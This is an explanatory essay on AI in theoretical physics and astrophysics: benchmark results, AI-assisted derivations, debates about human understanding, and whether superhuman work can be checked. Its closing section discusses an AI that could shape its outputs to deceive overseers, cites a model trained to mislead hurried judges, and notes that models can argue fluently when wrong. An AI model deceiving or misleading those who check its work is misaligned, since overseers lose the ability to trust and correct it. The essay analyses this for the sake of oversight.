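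The 12 in 250 is the share of apparent failures that were real, on questions the model had failed every time, not its overall error rate. On the corrected Humanity's Last Exam questions, about one attempt in five still failed. For those four benchmarks, the reviewers examined only answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. The study shows that the old low scores were misleading, but it is less precise about the correct scores.

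The remaining mistakes are the kind that matters in astrophysics. In one problem, a projectile explodes, and the model treated the fragments as if they had all landed at the same moment. It used a correct principle about the motion of the centre of mass in a case where it doesn't apply. In other cases, the model borrowed a minus sign from a paper on a slightly different quantity, or left out a special case that the question allowed. An astrophysicist who applied a standard formula to a star outside its range would make the same sort of error, even though the arithmetic would look perfect.

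### Why strong calculators have made no breakthrough

Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents working alone have solved important open problems in mathematics but have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, even though some models outperform specialists at calculation. Their main explanation is that calculation comes late in research. Physicists first build a theory, decide what to ask of it, and turn that question into something they can calculate, and the 50 problems start after those steps.

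They add two observations from working with the models. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher switches to a simpler one that is just as interesting, but current agents do this badly. The agents also lack what physicists call taste. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team says that these are impressions it can't quantify, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that its observations imply nothing about future systems.

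Ansari and colleagues applied agents of the kind that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures to several unsolved problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics and reported a solve rate of 14 per cent (11 or 12 problems). Each solution would be a new result if correct. However, four AI models did the grading without reference solutions, so the figure measures how often other models graded Astra's answers as correct. The benchmark also used problems whose solutions can be checked comparatively clearly, which makes them more suitable for AI than most of physics.

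John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks the interesting part of physics comes earlier, when people encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it. According to the same article, mathematics may have moved faster partly because mathematicians can turn their arguments into code that a computer checks, which physicists have barely begun to do. If so, the models may lack feedback as much as taste. It may take decades to discover that an idea about dark matter is wrong, far longer than the minutes a computer needs to reject a wrong proof.

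Raju doesn't plan another set of problems. He said the contributors had already submitted the hardest ones they could devise, and that unresolved research questions can't serve as a test because nobody has the answers. Physicists may therefore be running out of questions that can measure how well the best models calculate.

### A formula for gluons

A result from February 2026 shows how people and models can divide research. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate how likely a collision is from a quantity called its amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations. By standard arguments, the amplitude should be zero in the simplest approximation when one gluon has one orientation and all the others have the opposite. Four physicists and an OpenAI vice-president showed that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta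 line up in a particular way.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The physicists identified the special alignment and calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions were very complicated, and their length grew faster than exponentially with the number of gluons.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, reduced these expressions to much simpler ones. It then noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
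3. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof.
4. The authors confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard method of building large amplitudes from smaller ones, and that it behaves correctly when the energy of one particle approaches zero.

The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing it up, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). By March a second paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), had extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. The paper's five-particle amplitude has 44 terms when written out in full, but in one special region it simplifies to a product of three short factors.

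OpenAI presented the gluon result as an interaction that many physicists had expected not to occur. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) describes it more modestly, as confirming an earlier conjecture about where the amplitude is non-zero, and says the textbook statement remains true for ordinary momenta. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whose comment OpenAI published, had come across these processes about fifteen years earlier. He had long suspected that computers could take over the fiddly work of finding simple formulas. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), called the result genuinely new but asked how far the method generalises.

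People chose the question and found the gap in the textbook argument, and the models found the pattern and proved it. The Gazette says that the model "broke the logjam", so the authors had been stuck. They might have got unstuck without it, since people had often found simple formulas hidden in long expressions in this part of physics well before language models existed.

In a similar case closer to astrophysics, Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff reported in 2026 on the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would emit. Cosmic strings are hypothetical thin threads of energy left over from the early universe. The AI system searched for exact formulas for an integral in the calculation, and a program checked its attempts against numerical values. As with the gluons, people had already defined the problem and could test an answer.

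### The claim of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed a much larger result, a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. They include quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and what OpenAI calls a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of known particles. Proving that such a theory exists means showing that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. Physicists have used these theories with great success for half a century without being able to show this.

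OpenAI has not released the full physics work. It passed the result to a group led by David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for helping to develop quantum chromodynamics. The group includes Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist who has worked on the existence problem for decades. A Romanian news report, *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, adds that the group may decide when to publish and that OpenAI will claim no academic credit. According to the report, the group must also check whether the AI's output credits the right people for the ideas it builds on.

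Punto Informatico's *OpenAI annuncia tre importanti scoperte scientifiche* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisers objected to this arrangement. They were concerned that giving a few experts early access is unfair to the others and that the choice of experts could be biased. OpenAI acknowledged the risks and kept to its plan. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* says that the company confirmed the October results with Lean, software that checks proofs step by step. But outsiders can't repeat that check on work they don't have access to.

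If the proof holds, it will be by far the strongest case of an AI solving a physics-related problem that people had failed to solve for decades. It would still be a mathematical result, giving a rigorous basis to theories that physicists already use. A proof that a unified theory is consistent would not show that nature obeys it. For now, the claim is less secure than the gluon formula, which anyone with the training can check.

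### From single tasks to whole projects

An astrophysics project involves a series of small decisions about which data to trust, which corrections to apply and whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could handle such a series by having them reproduce published astrophysics papers. Astrophysics suits this test because much of its research relies on archived data and computation, with little laboratory work. *ReplicationBench* split each paper into tasks covering its set-up, derivations, data analysis and code, and experts who studied the agents' attempts found a wide variety of failures. Those agents ran on 2025 models, which were much weaker than the ones Chandra and colleagues tested, so the failures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The test's design is still right, because it would reveal an early mistake, like GLM's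 sign error, that makes all the later results wrong.

Astronomers disagree about how close AI agents are to doing whole projects. Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, cites a paper by the astronomer David Hogg, who sees AI beginning to design, carry out and even referee projects, particularly on the data side. Rao can imagine someone in the near future giving an AI a one-line instruction to search an observatory's public data for a new example of a certain kind of galaxy and write the paper. But he assumes that AI "can write papers but cannot do astrophysics", meaning that it lacks the creative insight behind the best work. He acknowledges that he has no rigorous proof of this. He supposes that there is a level of quality only people can reach and that AI will approach it over time, but he gives no way to measure where that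 level is.

Rao also cites a recent single-author paper on Cygnus X-3, a pair of stars that gives off X-rays, as a sign that astronomers can now do serious work without junior colleagues. The author used AI for editing and formatting, which may well have saved him time, but he did the astrophysics himself.

AI can now draft a physics paper faster than people can check it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and draft a paper together. The models finished in a few hours, and people then spent weeks checking the draft and its calculations. This is one anecdote, but it agrees with the gluon case, where 12 hours of machine work led to a week of human work. If agents began to produce astrophysics papers at this rate, reviewers would face the same overload that Bodkin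 and colleagues expect AI-written code to cause.

Agents can also run some experiments. At Yale, Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. The News International reports that it can do a week of human work in one night. Logan Wright, a Yale physicist who works on such set-ups, expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that people can't understand. Astronomers can't experiment on galaxies, but an agent could in principle choose where a telescope points next, and AI has already proposed designs for gravitational-wave detectors.

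### Which tasks need AI

A survey like Rubin's produces more alerts than any feasible number of people could sort, so the sorting has to be automated. The classifiers that do it are narrow, and an astronomer could make most of their individual decisions.

Calculation is different, because experts can still do it. *TheoPhysEval* estimates that a specialist could solve a typical problem in its set without AI, although some contributors used AI tools and a few of their answers were wrong. The models are cheaper and faster, cover more fields than any physicist, and catch errors. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already have surpassed the best researchers at concrete calculation, which would make them narrowly superhuman in the sense that step 3 requires. But a physicist who refused to use them could still do the work, only more slowly. The October 2026 proof is the best candidate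 for a calculation or derivation that people could not manage alone, but nobody outside a small group can judge it yet.

Physicists still judge people to be better than AI at choosing questions, though that judgement partly reflects what physicists find interesting. No AI has yet produced a new theory of nature that observations have confirmed. It is unclear whether people need AI to answer the hardest questions, such as the nature of dark matter, or just need better data. Showing that a problem requires a generally superhuman system would mean showing that people with good data, narrow programs and today's models could not solve it, and nobody has done this for any problem in astrophysics.

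## Is a correct answer enough if nobody understands it?

Whether anyone needs a superhuman AI depends on what they want from it. If an AI correctly identified what dark matter is, but no physicist could follow its reasoning, that would satisfy someone who only wanted the answer, while someone who wanted people to understand the universe would have another fact to explain. Astronomers disagree about which of these aims their field serves.

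### Why people do astrophysics

Hogg (2026), an astronomer at New York University, claims in *Why do we do astrophysics?* that essentially nobody in the field works to learn the answers. He argues that anyone able to earn a doctorate in astrophysics could earn enough elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists. A person who only wanted to know how the universe works would therefore start a hedge fund and pay an institute to find out. Jim Simons did roughly this, and Hogg thinks he brought about more results than any astrophysicist. Hogg concludes that those who become astrophysicists anyway must want to do the work.

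Hogg adds that the results of astrophysics have no practical use, apart from the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Astronomers have spent years and billions of dollars measuring the age of the universe, but nobody's life depends on whether it is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years.

The hedge fund argument proves less than Hogg claims. Money can't buy the experience of working out an answer. A researcher might want that experience and still care a great deal about the answer, just as a hiker who ignores the cable car still wants to reach the top. The argument also covers only astrophysicists, but the public pays for most of the telescopes, and Hogg counts the public's love of astronomy among the field's benefits. He also allows that long-term achievements, such as the theory of gravity or the discovery of dark matter, might matter as much as the people who do the work, and achievements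 like these are what someone would want a superhuman system for.

### Two policies that Hogg rejects

Hogg assumes that language models will become as good as people at analysing astronomical data, but no better. He then considers two extreme responses to this.

Under the "let-them-cook" approach, machines would conceive, carry out and write up most of astrophysics, and people would read, vet and discuss the results. Hogg takes this seriously. It would produce new knowledge efficiently and please the public almost as much as human astrophysics does. But he believes people become astrophysicists only by doing new research. If machines did all of it, there would eventually be no astrophysicists, and the subject would die out at universities.

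Hogg doubts that people and machines could simply share the work. He estimates that a machine can finish in minutes a project that takes a team months, making it about 10⁵ times faster. US astronomers alone control enough computers to run about 10⁴ copies at once. Together, the copies could write papers at up to 10⁵ × 10⁴ = 10⁹ times the rate of one person. Astronomers would have to check and cite the ones relevant to their own work. Hogg suspects that the figure is too high, since nobody has a billion good ideas a year, but he still expects machines to dominate. The estimate also leaves out projects that have to wait for a telescope, which a faster author would not speed up much.

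"Ban-and-punish" would forbid language models for all but menial tasks and penalise anyone who used them. Astrophysics would go on much as it did in 2019. Hogg objects that astronomers would have to police one another and keep improving their methods of detection as machine writing became harder to spot. He also argues that refusing a more efficient method would waste other people's money, and that a ban would violate academic freedom.

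He thinks there must be a middle way but can't find one. He passes on two rules of thumb from colleagues. The first is to ask a model only for help one would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author, such as finding a paper but not writing the introduction. The second is never to give readers something that took much less time to write than it takes to read. His only firm proposal is that researchers disclose how they used a model, which might have to include every exchange with it.

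Rao is more hopeful. He thinks astrophysicists already put more effort into publishing than into astrophysics, because universities and funders judge them by counting papers. Once machines can produce routine papers, he expects the count to mean nothing, and people will have to do deeper work to stand out. He imagines an open system that rates papers from 1 to 10. If machines could reach 5, people would write papers below that level mainly to train themselves, and would try to write better ones.

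Rao expects postdoctoral jobs, the temporary posts that follow a doctorate, to disappear along with most doctoral places, and astrophysicists to learn on the job instead. His hope also depends on his assumption that AI cannot do the creative part of the work. A superhuman system of the kind step 3 describes would do that part too, so his reply doesn't help with that case.

### A test for handing over work

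*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, by Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University, deals with that case directly. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so their argument for human science can't rest on the machine's mistakes. They propose a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding:** researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group remain able to make sense of the results, argue for them and challenge them without its help, and don't lose the skills this takes.
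- **Human direction:** people who can be held to account decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Much work passes this test. An AI may check that an analysis can be reproduced, provided the researchers understand the analysis. It may suggest interpretations, but a named author should take responsibility for the conclusion. Students should carry out their methods without AI until they are competent. Let-them-cook would fail on direction because the machines would choose the projects. It would probably also fail on understanding, because people would lose their skills. Ban-and-punish would forbid much of the work that passes.

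Hogg wants people to go on doing science, and so do Heidari and Mohseni at Carnegie Mellon, but for different reasons. If a machine did all the research and then taught everyone the results perfectly, Hogg would say this took away the point of the subject. Heidari and Mohseni would object less, as long as people could still criticise the results and carry on without the machine.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for insisting on human understanding. It is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, including the AI's, and a society can't govern itself using claims it can't contest. The second reason matters most for oversight, because a system that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate on new kinds of problem, and may not share people's aims. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if someone could verify that an AI system shared human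 aims. The third reason is weak in astrophysics, where few public decisions depend on the mass of a dark matter particle. Someone who cares only about answers can reject the first reason without making any factual mistake.

The test allows people to use results they can't explain. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" when accepted methods have confirmed it, and "understood" when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They want papers to state which of their AI-found results nobody can explain, and to say when an argument relies on one. Funders should pay for explaining these results, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong or that many other findings depend on.

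They also allow researchers to proceed without understanding their results when the stakes are exceptional. The people affected, or their representatives, must make this decision democratically and openly, and explaining the results must be a priority later. An approaching asteroid might justify this, but research on dark matter would not.

### What it means to understand a galaxy

Whether a correct answer is enough depends on what "understanding" means, and in astronomy it means more than having the right equations. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) uses the evolution of galaxies as an example. Physicists know the forces involved very well, and their simulations reproduce much of what astronomers observe. To understand a galaxy, they must also grasp how its large-scale behaviour emerges from those forces, what sequence of events gave it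 its present shape, and how its surroundings affected it.

Ting, an astronomer, and his two philosopher co-authors favour the view that people understand a system when they can describe its features, communicate them so that others can reconstruct the system in their own minds and, where possible, control it. Nobody can control a galaxy, so understanding in astronomy depends mostly on communication. By this standard, a machine's theory would not count as understanding if nobody could explain it to a colleague, however accurate its predictions were.

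The three also describe a more lenient standard, "pragmatic understanding", which is skill in using knowledge and tools to achieve scientific aims reliably. It comes in degrees. Two decades ago, some theorists dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations because they thought real understanding required a solution on paper. Astronomers now accept simulations, and Ting and colleagues suggest that AI models with opaque inner workings may gain acceptance in the same way. The comparison is incomplete because people choose the equations in a simulation but not the rules that a trained network ends up using. They can also remove an equation from a simulation, such as the one for heat from exploding stars, to see what changes.

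Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't follow, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site reporting on an extract from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. He finds this completely unacceptable because, for him, the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles.

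Krenn has spent years building programs that design physics experiments. According to Krenn and Champion (2026), the programs have found designs that no human physicist could, including some for extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) granted that an oracle able to predict every particle physics experiment would revolutionise science, but thought that scientists would still want more than its predictions. Krenn doesn't think the loss of understanding is inevitable, and hopes for tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, that break an incomprehensible solution into pieces people can understand.

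### Drugs, spacecraft and chess engines

People already rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium without one. According to The Living Library's description of Huckins's book, scientists have used AI "oracles" to design possible new drugs and help paralysed people speak again. It would be wrong to withhold such help until somebody could explain how it works.

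Astronomers also depend on things they can't inspect. Hogg's example is Gaia, a European spacecraft that mapped the stars. A military contractor built and operated it, and the scientists who process its data have had to reverse-engineer some of the decisions made on board about what to send to Earth. Hogg still thinks it was probably the most productive space mission in astrophysics of the past decade for its cost.

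Gaia is weaker support for relying on AI than it seems, because the contractor's engineers understood the spacecraft. Heidari and Mohseni point out that when one researcher relies on another, somebody understands the work and others can question that person. Drugs are a closer comparison, since nobody fully understood how they worked. But a drug helps a patient whether or not anyone can explain it, and clinical trials can show that it does. If Hogg is right that astrophysical results have almost no practical use, much of their value comes from people understanding them, so an answer that nobody understands loses more of its value in astrophysics than in medicine.

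How much an answer loses when nobody understands it depends on the question. If a machine established that a particular planet had life, the finding would be momentous even without an explanation. An unexplained answer to why the expansion of the universe is speeding up would be worth much less, because the explanation is what astronomers want. It might still help them decide what to look for next.

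Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay by Matthew Carter, starts with the example of chess. The best chess programs often play in ways that even grandmasters don't fully understand, and people trust them because they win. The scientific equivalent, which Carter calls the "legibility problem", is the risk that AI-generated knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding. He is more concerned with the systems' output than with their inner workings. An AI might use concepts that don't correspond to any human ones, or write in a form meant for other AIs.

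Carter thinks the main danger is that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret. He writes that discoveries people can't interpret can't be put to use, but his own example of metformin, a diabetes drug, shows that this is only partly true. Millions of people have taken it over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors can prescribe it because they know what it does and how much to give. People therefore need to understand a result to use it, but they don't always need to understand the reason for it. Carter proposes building archives for AI findings and systems that specialise in explaining them, without slowing the research down.

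Understanding can also lead to discoveries that prediction alone would miss. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four short equations. They implied the existence of waves nobody had detected, which later made radio possible. The essay argues that a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly and never found radio. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which a neural network trained on simulated orbits learned to predict how planets move but didn't uncover the laws behind the motion.

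Both examples are good reasons to want a general theory instead of a list of predictions, but they don't show that a human has to understand it, since a more capable machine might both find Maxwell's equations and think of radio. The case for human understanding still has to rest on its value in itself, people's need to catch errors, or their wish to govern themselves.

### Can people learn it afterwards?

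People might not have to choose between answers and understanding if they could get the answer first and learn the reasons later. Krenn and his colleagues have had some success with this. His program MELVIN designs quantum experiments, and they needed days or even weeks to understand what it had found. They then built a successor, THESEUS, whose output they can read almost immediately, according to Scientific American. Developers can also train language models to write explanations that are easier to check.

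The most direct attempt to teach people what a superhuman system has learned was in chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program AlphaZero had learned and human players had not, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero was trained by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

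The team proceeded in four steps:

1. **Choosing positions.** They looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger one knew there, it had learned late in its training.
2. **Extracting concepts.** When the network evaluates a position, it computes a long list of numbers, z. The team compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a second list, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

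   v · z (chosen line) is higher than v · z (rejected line)

   at each step. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The list v represents a concept that the chosen plan promotes. For a concept that the plan avoids, the comparison runs the other way.
3. **Filtering for teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
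4. **Filtering for novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left, so fewer than 20 in every thousand candidates survived both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles. They saw only moves, with no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

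| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Performance improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

These numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Some puzzles in the second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, although players at this level already do that. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two sets would have helped separate these explanations. Because the filters discarded nearly all the candidates, the study shows at most that people can acquire some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

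In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, which provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The detour was useful, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's defence. That allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. People had missed this idea, but they can follow it once somebody points it out. The researchers found it harder to say what this puzzle had in common with others that illustrated the same concept.

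Chess is unusually well suited to such teaching. Its rules are fixed, people have studied it for centuries, and AlphaZero plays so much better than any human that its moves can serve as the answer key. An open question in cosmology has no answer key, so a student who learned to match the machine's answers might be learning its mistakes. Grandmasters are also exceptionally good at learning ideas from examples without a verbal explanation, and Schut and colleagues note that other fields may need a new language to express what machines have learned.

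Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study, told Huckins that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, according to 72news.ru. She also doubted that scientists would be satisfied solving problems in a way they couldn't explain to colleagues. Ting and colleagues favour a standard by which a grandmaster who can find the move but can't explain the idea behind it has learned only part of that idea.

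## Why is work beyond human ability hard to check?

The open questions of cosmology have no answer key, so people would have to check an AI's answers in some other way. According to step 4 of the argument, they may be unable to if they cannot do the work themselves. The main reason to doubt this is that checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding it, as it did with Neptune.

### Where checking is easier

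*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a clear example from arithmetic, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks another person to recover them from the product. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

In a smaller example, checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by trial means dividing 8,633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 89, the 24th prime. Each extra digit in the primes makes this search nearly ten times longer, while the multiplication gets only slightly harder. Better methods exist, but they are also hopeless for Cook's numbers.

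Computer scientists make the difference between finding an answer and checking one precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, n. A method that takes n² or n³ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within such a time. For example, "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and the evidence is 89. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

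In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives everyday examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The second example is weaker, because a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether the code has security holes. Leike similarly says that people find large programs hard to evaluate because they miss subtle bugs, although they can much more easily confirm a bug that someone else has pointed out.

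In the travelling salesman problem, some claims are easy to check and others are hard. If someone claims to have a round trip through 30 cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, anyone can add up the distances. But if they claim that no shorter trip exists, nobody knows a quick way to check that in general. Astrophysics involves both kinds of claim. Astronomers can compare a theory's predictions with the data they have, but to know that no other theory explains the data better, they would have to consider theories that nobody has thought of.

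The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people who cite NP as grounds for optimism about checking are relying on a selected sample, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Turing's work implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A reader replied that a buyer who can't judge a program can ask for a different one. Astronomers could likewise reject any theory that came without an argument they could follow, but they would then reject the correct theory if it had no such argument.

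### The dispute among alignment researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that if an AI far smarter than people proposed a plan powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, people could not rely on checking it. The plan would have to use facts that people don't know, so they couldn't work out all its effects in advance. If they could, he reasoned, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. He compared this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner. That person would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws nobody had yet discovered.

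The medieval owner could still test the machine by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that people must judge before carrying them out, because a bad plan might leave nobody alive to correct it. A wrong theory of galaxy formation would not be that dangerous, and astronomers could keep testing it for as long as they liked. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to letting a superhuman system act on the world than to considering its astrophysical theories. However, he adds that a system that understands its situation could choose its outputs to deceive people, and it could do that with a theory as well as with a plan.

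Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it.

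When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave several. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works without knowing how to build it. Verifying that general relativity explains known phenomena well is much easier than inventing it. These examples support his general point, but in all of them people produced the work and explained it to others, so they are weaker evidence about a theory that no person could have produced.

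Other readers raised the problem of subtle flaws. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them refuted it. Kempe had made an honest mistake, and a deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find. Christiano answered that making useful computer hardware is probably much easier than making useless hardware that people believe is useful. He also thought that recognising a good argument against the fake hardware would be easier than making it.

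Whether deception is harder than honest work depends on how thorough the check is. It is plausible that deception is harder with hardware, which buyers can run on problems of their own. This is less plausible when the test is weak, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the trained model misled hurried judges.

One reader agreed that checking work is much easier than producing it but doubted that it is easy enough. If a theory would take people a million years of work to find and a thousandth of that to check, checking it would still take a thousand years.

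In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano disagree about how easy work is to check. He thinks Christiano believes checking is generally easy in some sense, and not only easier than producing the work. Wentworth expects flaws to go unnoticed even in ordinary goods such as keyboards, whose ergonomics many buyers can't judge. A critic replied that the argument depends on whether checking is easier than producing, so hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them.

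Wentworth's more serious objection is about buyers who lack expertise. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

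Wentworth believes that whenever people hand over mental work they could not do themselves, the main obstacle is their own ignorance. They don't know what to ask for and can't tell experts from charlatans. They often don't notice that the work has failed, so they can't improve it by trial and error either.

Several commenters objected that outsourcing works all the time. Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone on his own, but Apple sold a great many of them. Apollo 11 was extremely hard to engineer, yet anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. One of them also explained that Louis XV, despite his wealth, could not have bought a smallpox vaccine because doctors in his day had no standard way to find out whether a treatment worked.

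Wentworth accepted most of the point about Apollo. But he thinks that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the product is fairly standard and experts can recognise one another's mistakes even when clients can't. Patients, for example, are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. He also expects clients who understand a little more to get somewhat better results.

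Astrophysicists know far more than the client in the sketch. When two of the models in *TheoPhysEval* used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem, a specialist could see the mistake at once. But if an AI's work went beyond what any specialist knew, there would be no other expert to recognise its mistakes. If Wentworth is right that understanding helps by degrees, oversight would get gradually worse as the work moved further from what people know.

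### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a more general version of the buyer's problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two or more rival experts to believe. Since the layperson can't judge the subject directly, Goldman looks for evidence that requires less expertise, and he identifies five sources of it:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
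2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

The first source becomes less useful when the expert is an AI. Goldman allows that a novice who can't follow an argument might still notice which expert has an answer to every objection. But developers train language models to give answers that people like, so a model can be fluent and quick to reply whether or not it is right. Its arguments are still good evidence where a reader can check the steps.

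Agreement is worth something only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once one expert has endorsed a claim, the value of a second endorsement depends on the ratio

probability that the second expert agrees if the claim is true / probability that the second expert agrees if the claim is false

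Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a reviewer endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. An endorsement is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so one endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 82 per cent. Endorsements from three independent reviewers of this quality would raise it to 99 per cent. If the reviewers were exact copies of one AI system and always gave the same verdict, endorsements after the first would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 82 per cent even with a thousand copies.

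A superhuman system's credentials would be hard to establish because nobody would know enough to examine it the way a professor examines a student. Test scores are the nearest equivalent, but they mostly cover questions with known answers, and even those answers can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* reports errors in some of its own.

The interests behind an AI's work are also harder to assess than those behind a human expert's. An AI has no salary or career, but the company that sells it gains from impressive results. A novice can find out who paid for an expert's research, but there is no comparably simple way to find out what aims an AI has picked up in training.

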